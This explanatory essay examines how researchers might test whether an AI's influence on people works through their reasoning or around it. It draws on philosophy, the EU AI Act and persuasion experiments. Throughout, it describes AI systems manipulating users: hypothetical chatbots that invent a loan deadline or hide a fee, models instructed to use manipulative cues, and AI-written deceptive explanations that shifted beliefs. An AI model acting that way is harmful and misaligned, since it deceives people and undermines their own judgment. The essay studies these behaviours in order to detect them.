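# Bypassing Rational Agency as a Test for AI Manipulation

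## What it means to influence someone by going around their reasoning

People usually distinguish manipulation from both honest persuasion and force. On a widely held account, it differs because it changes what a person believes or chooses by bypassing their rational agency, meaning their capacity to form beliefs and make choices by weighing reasons. Philosophers have discussed this idea since the 1970s. It matters more in practice now that people take advice from chatbots about money, health and politics, and AI developers and European legislators have put versions of it into their rules. Applying such a rule requires a bypass test, a measurement meant to show whether an influence worked through a person's reasoning or around it.

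Suppose a borrower wants €10,000 over five years and leans towards loan B, at 5.5 per cent interest, over loan A, at 6 per cent. A chatbot points out that loan B carries a €400 fee and shows that B costs about €11,860 in total, against about €11,600 for A. The borrower checks the sums and switches. A different chatbot, talking to a similar borrower, falsely claims that loan A closes at midnight and that only a few are left, and never mentions costs. This borrower hurries and switches too. Both borrowers' ratings of the statement "loan A is the better loan for me" rise from 30 to 70 out of 100, and both end up with the cheaper loan.

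The two cases differ in what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the fee on loan B had been €40, B would have been about €100 cheaper than A, and an honest cost comparison would have given the borrower no reason to switch. The borrower who heard about midnight would have switched anyway, because even a real deadline is only a reason to decide tonight, not a reason to think that A costs less. The shift produced by the cost comparison is reason-responsive, meaning that it would have been smaller or absent if the reasons offered had been worse.

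### Definitions in use

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They regard evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest as legitimate. They rule out bribing people into a belief and exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. A chatbot may therefore tell a borrower that missed payments would put the family home at risk, even if this is alarming, provided that it is true and relevant to the borrower's choice. Experiments might show that a message bypassed someone's reasoning, but they can't settle whether the means were illegitimate, which is a moral judgment.

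In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, a term they use for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour. A rational persuader is open about the goal, supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if that evidence holds up under the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately circumvents or weakens the other person's capacity to reason, either by misrepresenting information or by exploiting biases and heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that rely on a few signs instead of all the evidence. False urgency is one of the eight manipulative cues they look for in a model's replies.

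They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always wrongs its target to some degree because it disrespects the person's deliberation, but it may not leave the person worse off. The borrower who fell for the midnight deadline and got the cheaper loan suffered only harm in the process. A bypass test is about process, so the loan's outcome cannot determine whether the borrower was manipulated.

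Other writers emphasize awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leaves them authentically endorsing the new belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) combines lack of awareness with bypassed reasoning, describing manipulators as often hiding their intentions, or playing on emotional and cognitive weaknesses, and so getting past deliberate scrutiny. But people can be aware of an influence that still bypasses their reasoning, as when a shopper knows that a countdown clock is a sales trick and still feels rushed by it.

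Intention is harder to handle when the influence comes from a machine. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open whether a system's outputs can be called manipulation when no human intention stands behind them. A bypass test avoids that problem because it examines what happened in the person, not what the AI meant. For the same reason, it cannot detect bad motives. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. If the agent does so because the person's vital signs look worrying, the prompt supports them. If it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules, the identical prompt may be exploitative. Measuring the person's response would not distinguish the two cases.

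European law attaches penalties to a definition of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The person must also take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent and child sexual abuse material, but they left point (a) unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

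The clause about a decision not otherwise taken does not separate honest from dishonest influence in the loan cases, because both borrowers chose a loan they would not have chosen alone. The distinction therefore depends on impairment, which the Act does not define. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret it as a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behaviour. Lawful persuasion stays outside the ban and may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The guidelines also tell authorities to ask whether a technique is likely to impair an average member of the group it affects, which an experiment on many people can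 help answer.

The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the courts could read the article differently. Fines for breaches run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Yet a year after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recorded no announced enforcement action. At that point, no authority had publicly had to decide what would count as proof of impairment.

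### Bypassing and subverting

The distinction between reasoned persuasion and other kinds of influence goes back at least to Plato, who contrasted dialectic with rhetoric. The modern version comes from the philosopher Lawrence Stern, who, according to Cohen (2025) in *An Elusive Concept*, described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" in order to get something done. Cohen considers this the most popular account of what distinguishes manipulation, though he criticizes it.

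The formula's two verbs, "bypass" and "subvert", describe different kinds of influence. Bypassing reasoning means avoiding it, as when an advertiser repeatedly shows a dull product next to pleasant images until people warm to it, without giving them anything to reason about. Subverting reasoning means engaging it and corrupting it, for instance by presenting a correlation as if it were evidence of a cause, or by giving someone so much relevant detail that they lose track. Cohen calls bypassing influence nonrational and subverting influence irrational.

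A third chatbot, trying to sell loan B, truthfully tells the borrower that B costs €191 a month and A costs €193, but never mentions the fee. The borrower thinks carefully, multiplies by sixty, and chooses the more expensive loan. The chatbot did not go around the borrower's reasoning, which worked as it should on information selected to mislead them. An experimenter who looked only for signs of careful thought would find them and judge the chatbot honest. One who varied the quality of the arguments might also see the borrower respond to the difference. Most of the proposed tests lean towards detecting absent reasoning, so they are likely to miss corrupted reasoning.

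Another difficulty is how literally to take "bypass." Robert Noggle sets out the options in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). In the strictest sense, the word covers only influence that skips deliberation altogether, which is how people imagine subliminal advertising and hypnosis work. Hardly any everyday manipulation would qualify, and those two techniques are almost certainly much less effective than people think. A looser sense covers hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum take this view, holding that manipulation works in ways people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This fits misdirection well but nagging badly, because people notice nagging. The loosest sense covers any nonrational influence, including wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

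Philosophers also have counterexamples in which a manipulator uses only good arguments. Some critics even doubt that there is a clear line between weighing reasons and relying on heuristics. The idea can still be useful for measurement, but these objections limit what a result can establish. If a test shows that a message bypassed people's reasoning, the message has a feature that manipulation often has, but that alone does not make it manipulation.

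The philosopher Moti Gorin offers the refinement most useful to an experimenter. He describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and he allows that it can do so without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. Without the word "deliberately", this describes something observable, because influence that tracks reasons should weaken as the reasons get worse, while influence that does not track them should change little. Noggle points out that philosophers mean several things by "reasons", which is a problem for any such test. A consideration may be a good reason in fact, by the person's own lights, or given the little time they have to decide. Whoever designs a test has to choose among these meanings, and the choice affects who fails it.

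### Coercion and deception

Coercion changes a person's options. A bank that threatens to close a customer's account unless they take loan A has made refusing worse for them, and the customer may be reasoning perfectly well when they give in. On Joseph Raz's account, which Noggle quotes, manipulation leaves the options unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Some philosophers instead place the two on one scale of pressure, with manipulation below coercion. Cohen objects that a coercive act can exert less pressure than a non-coercive one. A rich man's teasing offer of a million dollars for someone's shoes may be harder to resist than a mugger's threat of a beating, yet only the threat is coercive.

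Deception means causing false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a kind of manipulation, while Askell and Carlsmith list the two as separate failings. Cohen argues that neither is a kind of the other. Someone who constantly and sincerely praises a colleague to extract favours is manipulating them without saying anything false. A pedestrian who knows the way to the market but snaps "No clue!" at a stranger who asks has lied without manipulating anyone.

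A lie can work entirely through a person's reasoning. If a chatbot falsely claims that loan B has a €900 fee, a borrower who believes it will do the arithmetic correctly and turn B down, but would have kept B had the claimed fee been small. Because the borrower is responding to reasons, a test for bypassed reasoning would miss the lie, so it needs to be paired with a fact-check. When every statement is true, or there are no statements worth checking, testers can only examine whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning.

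### The basic persuasion experiment

Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from variations on one design. Participants rate a claim, often from 0 to 100. The experimenter then randomly assigns them to the influence being studied, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or to a control group that does something else. Afterward, everyone rates the claim again. Belief change is the average shift in the influenced group minus the average shift in the control group. If the average rating rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the belief change is 12 points.

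The control group shows how much ratings change on their own. People reconsider, or answer less carefully the second time, and three of those fifteen points would have come without the chatbot. Participants are assigned at random because people who volunteer for a persuasive conversation might be unusually easy to persuade. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences evenly across the groups, so the remaining gap is the effect of the conversation.

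Akbulut and colleagues ran this design nine times, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In the finance version, people divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, talked for at least five exchanges with a model instructed to favour one of them, and then divided the money again. About a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model with the same hidden goal that was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. The rest turned over cards with one-sided information and spoke to no AI. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, which is a smaller effect than a comparison with people who were shown nothing would find. The researchers also recorded whether people strengthened their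 view or crossed the midpoint, and whether they would then act on it, for example by staking bonus money.

The paper calls its main measure persuasive efficacy and explains in a footnote that it avoids the term manipulative efficacy because a change of mind after a conversation may result partly from persuasive cues and partly from manipulative ones. This is the design's central weakness for anyone who wants to know whether the influence went through people's reasoning or around it. Random assignment shows that the conversation caused the change, but the conversation contains both reasons and delivery cues, which are all the features of a message other than its reasons, such as its length, fluency, warmth and confidence. The experiment measures only their combined effect.

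The size of the belief change also doesn't show how someone was influenced. The two borrowers who switched to loan A both moved 40 points. A large change could come from strong evidence that people lacked or from strong pressure, and a small one could mean that the argument was poor or that people saw through a trick. An average can also combine people persuaded by the figures with people persuaded by the tone. Akbulut and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to count manipulative cues in the transcript. This measures how the AI behaved but doesn't show what changed the person's mind, and in their data the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success.

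### What a bypass test has to do

A measurement can show whether an influence went through someone's reasoning or around it only if the result would differ between the two cases. In the loan case, experimenters could vary the fee at random. If borrowers are responding to the reasons, those who see a €40 fee should move towards loan A much less than those who see a €400 fee, or not at all. If they are responding to the midnight deadline, the two groups should move about equally. Asking borrowers afterwards whether the chatbot was helpful wouldn't distinguish the cases, since both kinds of borrower may well say yes. The predicted difference also has to appear for other kinds of message. It could disappear, for example, in a policy debate where people already know the arguments.

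Any such test will produce some false positives, where it flags influence that worked through reasons, and some false negatives, where it passes influence that was manipulative. A developer who relies on a test with many false positives may train a model to avoid clear explanations because they are also warm and fluent. If the test has many false negatives, the developer will release a manipulative model that the test has cleared.

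A test for manipulation needs low error rates because manipulation might be rare, in which case most of the conversations it flags could be honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones and misses 20 per cent of the manipulative ones. It would flag 40 manipulative conversations and 95 honest ones, so about 70 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Real error rates are hard to establish because nobody has an independent record of what went on in each person's head. The nearest substitute is to try the test on cases that experimenters built themselves, such as a chatbot instructed to invent deadlines. Most of these designs compare groups, so they can show that a message tends to bypass people's reasoning but not that it did so for any particular person.

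Researchers have several ways to test whether an AI influenced people through their reasoning or around it. They can give some people strong arguments and others weak ones for the same conclusion, and see whether the weak ones change beliefs less. They can stop the AI from using facts and measure how persuasive it remains, or keep the content fixed and change only the delivery, so that any difference in effect must come from something other than the reasons. They can compare how far a person's belief moved with how far the evidence should have moved it under the rules of probability. They can ask people what they were thinking or what they remember, and estimate statistically how much of the effect passed through those thoughts. They can also check whether people keep the new belief weeks later or after hearing the opposing case, on the theory that beliefs people have reasoned their way into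 are more durable. When a subject is too hard for people to judge the arguments, researchers can check whether the AI succeeds more often when it argues for true answers than for false ones.

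## Comparing strong and weak arguments

The most direct bypass test compares strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion. The argument-strength gap is how much more the strong arguments change people's beliefs than the weak ones do, and it should be wide when those beliefs are reason-responsive. Social psychologists have run experiments like this since the late 1970s, though they wanted to know how carefully people think about what they hear.

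### Two routes to persuasion

These experiments are based on the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about a message's content. Someone who elaborates a lot weighs the arguments, recalls other relevant facts and thinks up objections, and moves towards the message's position if the resulting thoughts are mostly favourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. Someone who elaborates little takes the peripheral route and settles the question with a heuristic, such as trusting experts or going along with the majority.

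Daniel O'Keefe's *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* describes the routes as two ends of a scale, with people in the middle using some of both. Where someone falls depends on motivation and ability. People think harder about topics that affect them, and some think harder because they enjoy it, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People think less when something distracts them (experimenters have used static, beeps and flashing lights) or when they know little about the subject. As people think harder, the quality of the arguments should matter more, and delivery cues such as the speaker's credentials should matter less.

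Experimenters can't observe thinking directly, so they vary argument strength and motivation separately and check whether the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments widens when people have a reason to pay attention. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this with 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a tape arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The cover story was that a new chancellor was collecting policy proposals and that the students were rating the recordings for broadcast quality.

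Half the students read that the exam might start the following year, and half that it might start in ten years, after they had left. Half read that the proposal came from a high-school class, and half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor. Half heard strong arguments, which relied on statistics (for example, that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities), and half heard weak ones, which relied on opinion and anecdote (for example, that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job). One man recorded every tape, and each version made eight arguments at the same length. An earlier experiment by Shelly Chaiken had compared two arguments with six, so a listener could have preferred the longer list without thinking about its contents.

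The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores typically vary. Higher numbers are more favourable. Eighteen other students, surveyed about two years later without hearing a tape, averaged −0.18.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
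| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Averaged over the two sources, the gap between strong and weak arguments was about 1.1 among students who might have to sit the exam and about 0.3 among those who would not. The source's credentials mattered more to the second group, making a difference of about 0.7, compared with 0.1 in the first.

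One pair of cells poses a problem for using the gap as a bypass test. Students who thought the exam was ten years off and that the Carnegie Commission had proposed it ended up at 0.40 after strong arguments and 0.25 after weak ones. Compared with students who heard no tape, the weak arguments moved them about three quarters as far as the strong ones. The estimates are rough, with about 18 students in each cell, but a tester who saw only those two cells might conclude that the tape had bypassed the students' reasoning. But nothing in the strong tape's eight arguments would justify calling it manipulative. The students had little reason to concentrate and a respectable source to rely on.

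The experiment also shows that reasons and cues are hard to separate. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The Carnegie label made a smaller difference, 6.8 against 5.7. People infer competence from good arguments, so weakening the arguments also makes the speaker seem less qualified, which is itself a cue.

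### What counts as a weak argument

In a pretest, Petty and Cacioppo asked people to think about a large pool of arguments and write down their thoughts. They kept as "strong" the arguments that provoked mostly favourable thoughts and as "weak" those that provoked mostly counterarguments. O'Keefe objects that this defines argument quality by its effects, which makes the finding that strong arguments persuade people who think about them true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes him comparing the finding to announcing that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried."

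The objection is less damaging to a bypass test than to the theory. Suppose testers pretest arguments on careful readers and then find that a chatbot's users also respond differently to the strong and weak ones. This is useful evidence that the arguments' content influenced the users, but it doesn't show that they were following good reasons, because a fallacy that appeals to careful readers would pass the pretest as a strong argument. To show that people track the quality of reasons, testers need a standard of quality that doesn't depend on anyone being persuaded.

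The 2002 study, from the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands, used criteria from argumentation theory to assess Petty and Cacioppo's own 18 short arguments for the exam. Each argument has a type, such as an appeal to advantages or an inference to an explanation, and each type comes with questions that a critic should ask. One strong argument was that grades at Duke University rose 31 per cent after it introduced the exam, against 8 per cent at comparable universities without one, because the exam made students and teachers work harder. A critic should ask whether anything else could explain the rise. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, answered the relevant questions for all 18 arguments. About 25 per cent of the answers for the weak arguments were unfavourable, against 3 per cent for the strong ones. Petty and Cacioppo had therefore separated better arguments from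 worse ones, even though their method did not guarantee it.

Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments that other researchers had pretested and found that some named consequences that were irrelevant to the audience, or even undesirable. One of the weak arguments for the exam was that it would make students more anxious, which is a reason to oppose the exam and can push people away from the conclusion. This may explain some of the gap in the 1981 experiment, where students who faced the exam and heard weak arguments ended up less favourable than those who heard nothing, though the difference was not statistically significant. If testers gave a chatbot weak arguments of this sort, they would measure a large gap and might clear a chatbot that deserved suspicion.

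An argument from consequences can be weak because the consequence is undesirable or because it is unlikely to follow. Areni and Lutz (1988) concluded in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that the exam studies had mixed the two up. Their raters saw that the strong arguments promised more attractive results but saw no difference in how likely those results were. Likelihood is harder to judge because it requires checking whether the evidence supports the claim. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, varied the two separately and found that texts were more persuasive when they promised more desirable results.

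The Nijmegen researchers tested likelihood alone on 60 students. All of them read that an oral exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher starting salaries, but in the weak version the support for each claim was flawed. The university where grades rose had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The evidence that teaching had improved came from a teacher, and the evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school. These flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to face the exam the next year. Only two of the 302 thoughts that participants wrote down mentioned the flaws. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on attitudes, but the small number of complaints suggests that hardly anyone noticed the flaws.

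A bypass test built on these texts would have falsely detected manipulation. The students read an ordinary text that used no pressure or tricks, but the gap between strong and weak arguments was close to zero because they didn't spot the errors.

People have some ability to judge argument quality. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues asked people without training to rank arguments and explain their rankings, the explanations used criteria that informal logic also recognizes. But these people were comparing arguments side by side, which makes flaws easier to see, while a chatbot user usually sees one argument at a time. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that researchers can at least identify objectively bad arguments, and they propose eight criteria for doing so. That would be enough for a bypass test, which needs reliably weak arguments more than it needs a theory of what makes an argument good.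 Researchers would also have to check that ordinary readers can see the flaws when they look for them.

### How well the pattern holds

*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann, reports the same pattern in advertising. Strong claims for a product made more difference to students who had a personal stake in it, and celebrity endorsers made more difference to those who did not. Christopher Carpenter combined the results of such experiments in a 2015 meta-analysis and found that, overall, argument quality mattered more when people were able and motivated to think. That result should be discounted somewhat, because researchers pretest their arguments to make them differ, and experiments in which the arguments turn out not to differ are less likely to be published.

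The kind of motivation also matters. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) combined earlier studies and found that people became more responsive to strong arguments when their practical prospects were at stake, as with the exam, but harder to persuade when their values were. On O'Keefe's account, prior knowledge should help people weigh a message, but in *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation reporting two experiments, the expected pattern appeared only among people who knew little about the topic. People who already hold many opinions on a topic may judge a message by whether it fits those opinions. The gap that testers measure between strong and weak arguments on a dull question about loans may therefore not carry over to immigration or gun control.

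In a 1983 study, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris gave just over 100 students strong or weak arguments for the comprehensive exam. The gap between responses to the strong and weak arguments was much larger among students high in need for cognition. Many Labs 3, a project in which researchers at 20 sites repeated older psychology experiments, reran the study with 2,365 people and found no such difference. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed because people still found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones.

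That surviving effect of argument strength accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings in Many Labs 3, compared with about 59 per cent in 1983, setting aside the 1983 study's other factors. For testing an AI, this drop matters more than whether thoughtful people show a bigger gap between their ratings of strong and weak arguments.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that Many Labs 3 had departed from good practice. It had, for instance, measured need for cognition with a short scale that proved less reliable than the full one. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then compared a revised procedure with the Many Labs 3 one in a 2017 experiment, and only the revised procedure reproduced the original pattern. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. They found the original pattern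 at about an eighth of the size reported in 1983, but could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better. They still recommend it for future work, with large samples.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that replications teach little when their results have several possible explanations. A small gap between the persuasive effects of strong and weak arguments in an AI test has the same problem. Careful modern studies of harmless written arguments often find small gaps too, so a tester who expects the large textbook gap from 1981 is likely to see bypassed reasoning where there may be none.

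In an older experiment, the gap almost disappeared when the favour was small. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published a study in 1978 in which someone approached people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. The person gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies, as everyone there did). When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent with the real reason and 93 per cent with the empty one. When it was large, the figures were 24 per cent, 42 per cent and 24 per cent.

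For small favours, anything that sounded like a reason was enough, and a real reason beat an empty one by only one percentage point. For large favours, the gap was 18 points. The requests differed only in size, so the gap depended on how much people had at stake, not on how the asker behaved. Agreeing to a request isn't the same as changing a belief, but many of the questions people ask chatbots matter to them about as much as a place in the photocopier queue.

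### Running the test on a chatbot

In the two-loan example, the experimenters recruit people who lean towards loan B because of its lower interest rate, and a chatbot argues that loan A is better.

1. The experimenters write two sets of true reasons for choosing loan A. The strong set says that B's €400 fee makes it about €260 dearer over five years and that B charges for early repayment. The weak set says that A's bank is older and that a customer in the next town was happy with it.
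2. People who are told to look for flaws read both sets without the chatbot, and confirm that the weak set is a poor case for A without being a case against it.
3. The same model presents one set or the other, with the same number of reasons, at the same length and in the same tone. Judges who don't know which set it was using check that the tone really did stay the same.
4. The experimenters run the basic persuasion experiment on the claim "loan A is the better loan for me", with three groups: strong reasons, weak reasons and a control.

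Keeping the tone constant is harder in a live conversation than on a tape. A borrower given the weak reasons may ask what each loan costs in total. If the chatbot answers honestly, it has supplied the strong argument, and if it dodges the question, it is evasive with only one group. Fixed written messages avoid this problem, but then the experiment no longer studies a conversation.

Suppose the experimenters test two chatbots, Finch and Wren. All the numbers here are invented.

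| | Finch | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change with strong reasons | 14 points | 14 points |
| Belief change with weak reasons | 12 points | 4 points |
| Argument-strength gap | 2 points | 10 points |

An ordinary persuasion experiment using only strong reasons would rate the two chatbots as equally persuasive. With weak reasons, Wren loses more than two thirds of its effect, so most of its influence depends on what it says about the loans. Finch keeps about 86 per cent of its effect, so something other than the quality of its reasons moves people, possibly warmth, confidence, or the borrowers' trust in AI.

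Random variation limits how precisely an experiment can measure these gaps. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 500 people, the 95 per cent margin of error on a gap is about 3 points. Wren's gap would plausibly lie between 7 and 13 and Finch's between −1 and 5, so Finch's reasons may have made no difference. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,800 people in each group.

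Even an exact measurement of Finch's gap would leave several possible explanations. Borrowers may have been inattentive, like the people at the photocopier. The experimenters can check by promising some of them a bonus for picking the cheaper loan. If the gap then grows from 2 points to 9, Finch's users can weigh its reasons but hadn't been bothering to, so its influence depends on their not trying. Finch could still be at fault, since a chatbot that hurries or distracts people also makes them think less.

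The weak reasons may also have been too good. In the 1981 experiment, students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones at 4.5. If borrowers rated Finch's two sets at 7 and 6, we would expect a small gap in results for any speaker, however honest. The Nijmegen failure is the opposite, because the weak arguments really are worse but readers can't tell. Step 2 guards against both failures. If even readers looking for flaws can't find them, the test doesn't apply.

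Deference is harder to deal with. A borrower may think that the chatbot has read both contracts, that its recommendation is probably sound, and that its particular reasons hardly matter. That person would follow Finch whether its arguments were strong or weak. Whether relying on an apparent expert in this way counts as reasoning or bypasses it is a dispute about heuristics, which the gap between the results for strong and weak arguments can't settle.

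Giving the same two sets of reasons to other borrowers on a plain, unsigned sheet of paper would help with most of these problems. If the sheet also produces a gap of 2 points, the small gap comes from the reasons or the readers, not from Finch's manner. If the sheet produces a gap of 10 points, Finch has made people less sensitive to the quality of the case, and the experimenters have good grounds to examine how it talks. This comparison also removes the need for a fixed threshold, which the replication results make impossible to set with any confidence.

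A large gap needs checking too. If strong reasons moved borrowers 2 points towards loan A and weak ones moved them 8 points away, the gap would be 10, the same as Wren's, even though the chatbot had barely persuaded anyone. Experimenters therefore need to report the change in each group as well as the gap. The test also cannot detect a chatbot that has good arguments for a false conclusion.

### Valid and invalid explanations from an AI

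That last weakness shows up in an experiment with AI-written text, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict of true or false and could revise their answer. Some also saw a short explanation. About half the verdicts were wrong, and the explanations that came with them defended the wrong answer. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote all the explanations, and there was no statistical difference between the honest and deceptive ones in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

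Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. Neither a good score on a test of reflective thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people. However, people found logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the deception. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025), the version published a year later, reports the same result.

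An explanation is invalid in this sense when it would not support the verdict even if it were true. For example, one explanation for a headline about the American television channel Newsmax planning to expand was that Newsmax had vocally supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Neither fact shows that it planned to expand. Comparing valid with invalid explanations is close to comparing strong with weak arguments, and shows a positive gap.

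The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment's size suggests. Each headline had one honest and one deceptive explanation, so no headline had both a valid and an invalid argument for the same wrong verdict. The headlines whose deceptive explanations were invalid may have been harder to believe for other reasons. Testing each headline with both a valid and an invalid deceptive explanation would remove that doubt.

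Grading the explanations was difficult too. When choosing the material, each researcher separately broke the explanations into premises and conclusions and checked whether the conclusions followed from the premises, which is an independent standard of the kind O'Keefe asked for. For the analysis, they also had GPT-4, a later model, score how likely the public would be to believe that each premise supported the verdict. Such a score is itself a prediction of persuasion, so the finding that explanations with higher scores persuade more is nearly true by definition, like O'Keefe's example of the bachelors. The material also contained a factual error. One of the trivia items printed as an example, "The black box in a plane is black", is labelled true, with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint, but flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation stated.

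If the finding about logic holds up, the deceptive explanations worked much as the invented €900 fee on loan B would. People discounted explanations that didn't support their conclusions and were more often misled by those that did, so a tester who looked only at the argument-strength gap would have passed the deceptive system.

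## Taking the facts out of an AI's case

Experimenters can avoid the difficult task of grading arguments as strong or weak by removing the arguments altogether. In this method, called ablation, they take one ingredient out of an influence that works and measure how much of the effect is left. If the effect collapses, that ingredient was necessary, but if it survives, something else was producing it or was able to replace the missing ingredient.

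A bypass test removes the evidence from an AI's case. Suppose a chatbot arguing for loan A moves borrowers 14 points when it can talk about fees and total costs. The experimenters then forbid it to mention any fact about either loan, and it still moves borrowers 9 points. Those 9 points can't come from weighing the costs, because the borrowers never heard them. They may reflect influence that bypasses reasons, but a borrower might also sensibly trust a recommendation from a system that seems to know about loans.

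### Conspiracy theories, arm by arm

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. The same researchers had shown in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they wanted to know why. American adults recruited online each described a theory they found credible and explained what convinced them. An AI model condensed each answer into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They rated the same sentence again after three rounds of chat in which the AI argued against the theory. The analysis covers only people who named an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more. Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination, a cover-up of alien visits and the idea that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September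 2001.

The original effect could have occurred because people responded to the evidence, deferred to a machine they took to be neutral, or warmed to a patient and friendly conversation. The belief measure might also have exaggerated the change. Study 1 randomly assigned 1,290 people to the original conversation or to one of seven variants, each of which removed something one of these explanations relies on. The table's last column gives the share of people who started above 50 and finished below it.

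| Version | What is different | Fall in belief (points) | Crossed below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argues with reasons and evidence | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Overt | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
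| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate the theory before setting out their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No Facts | The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline, by about 7 points. Participants in the Overt version knew what the AI was trying to do, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which matters for definitions of manipulation that depend on hidden influence. The Concise version cut the AI's output from about 1,230 words per conversation to 590 without weakening the effect, so people were not simply worn down by the amount of text.

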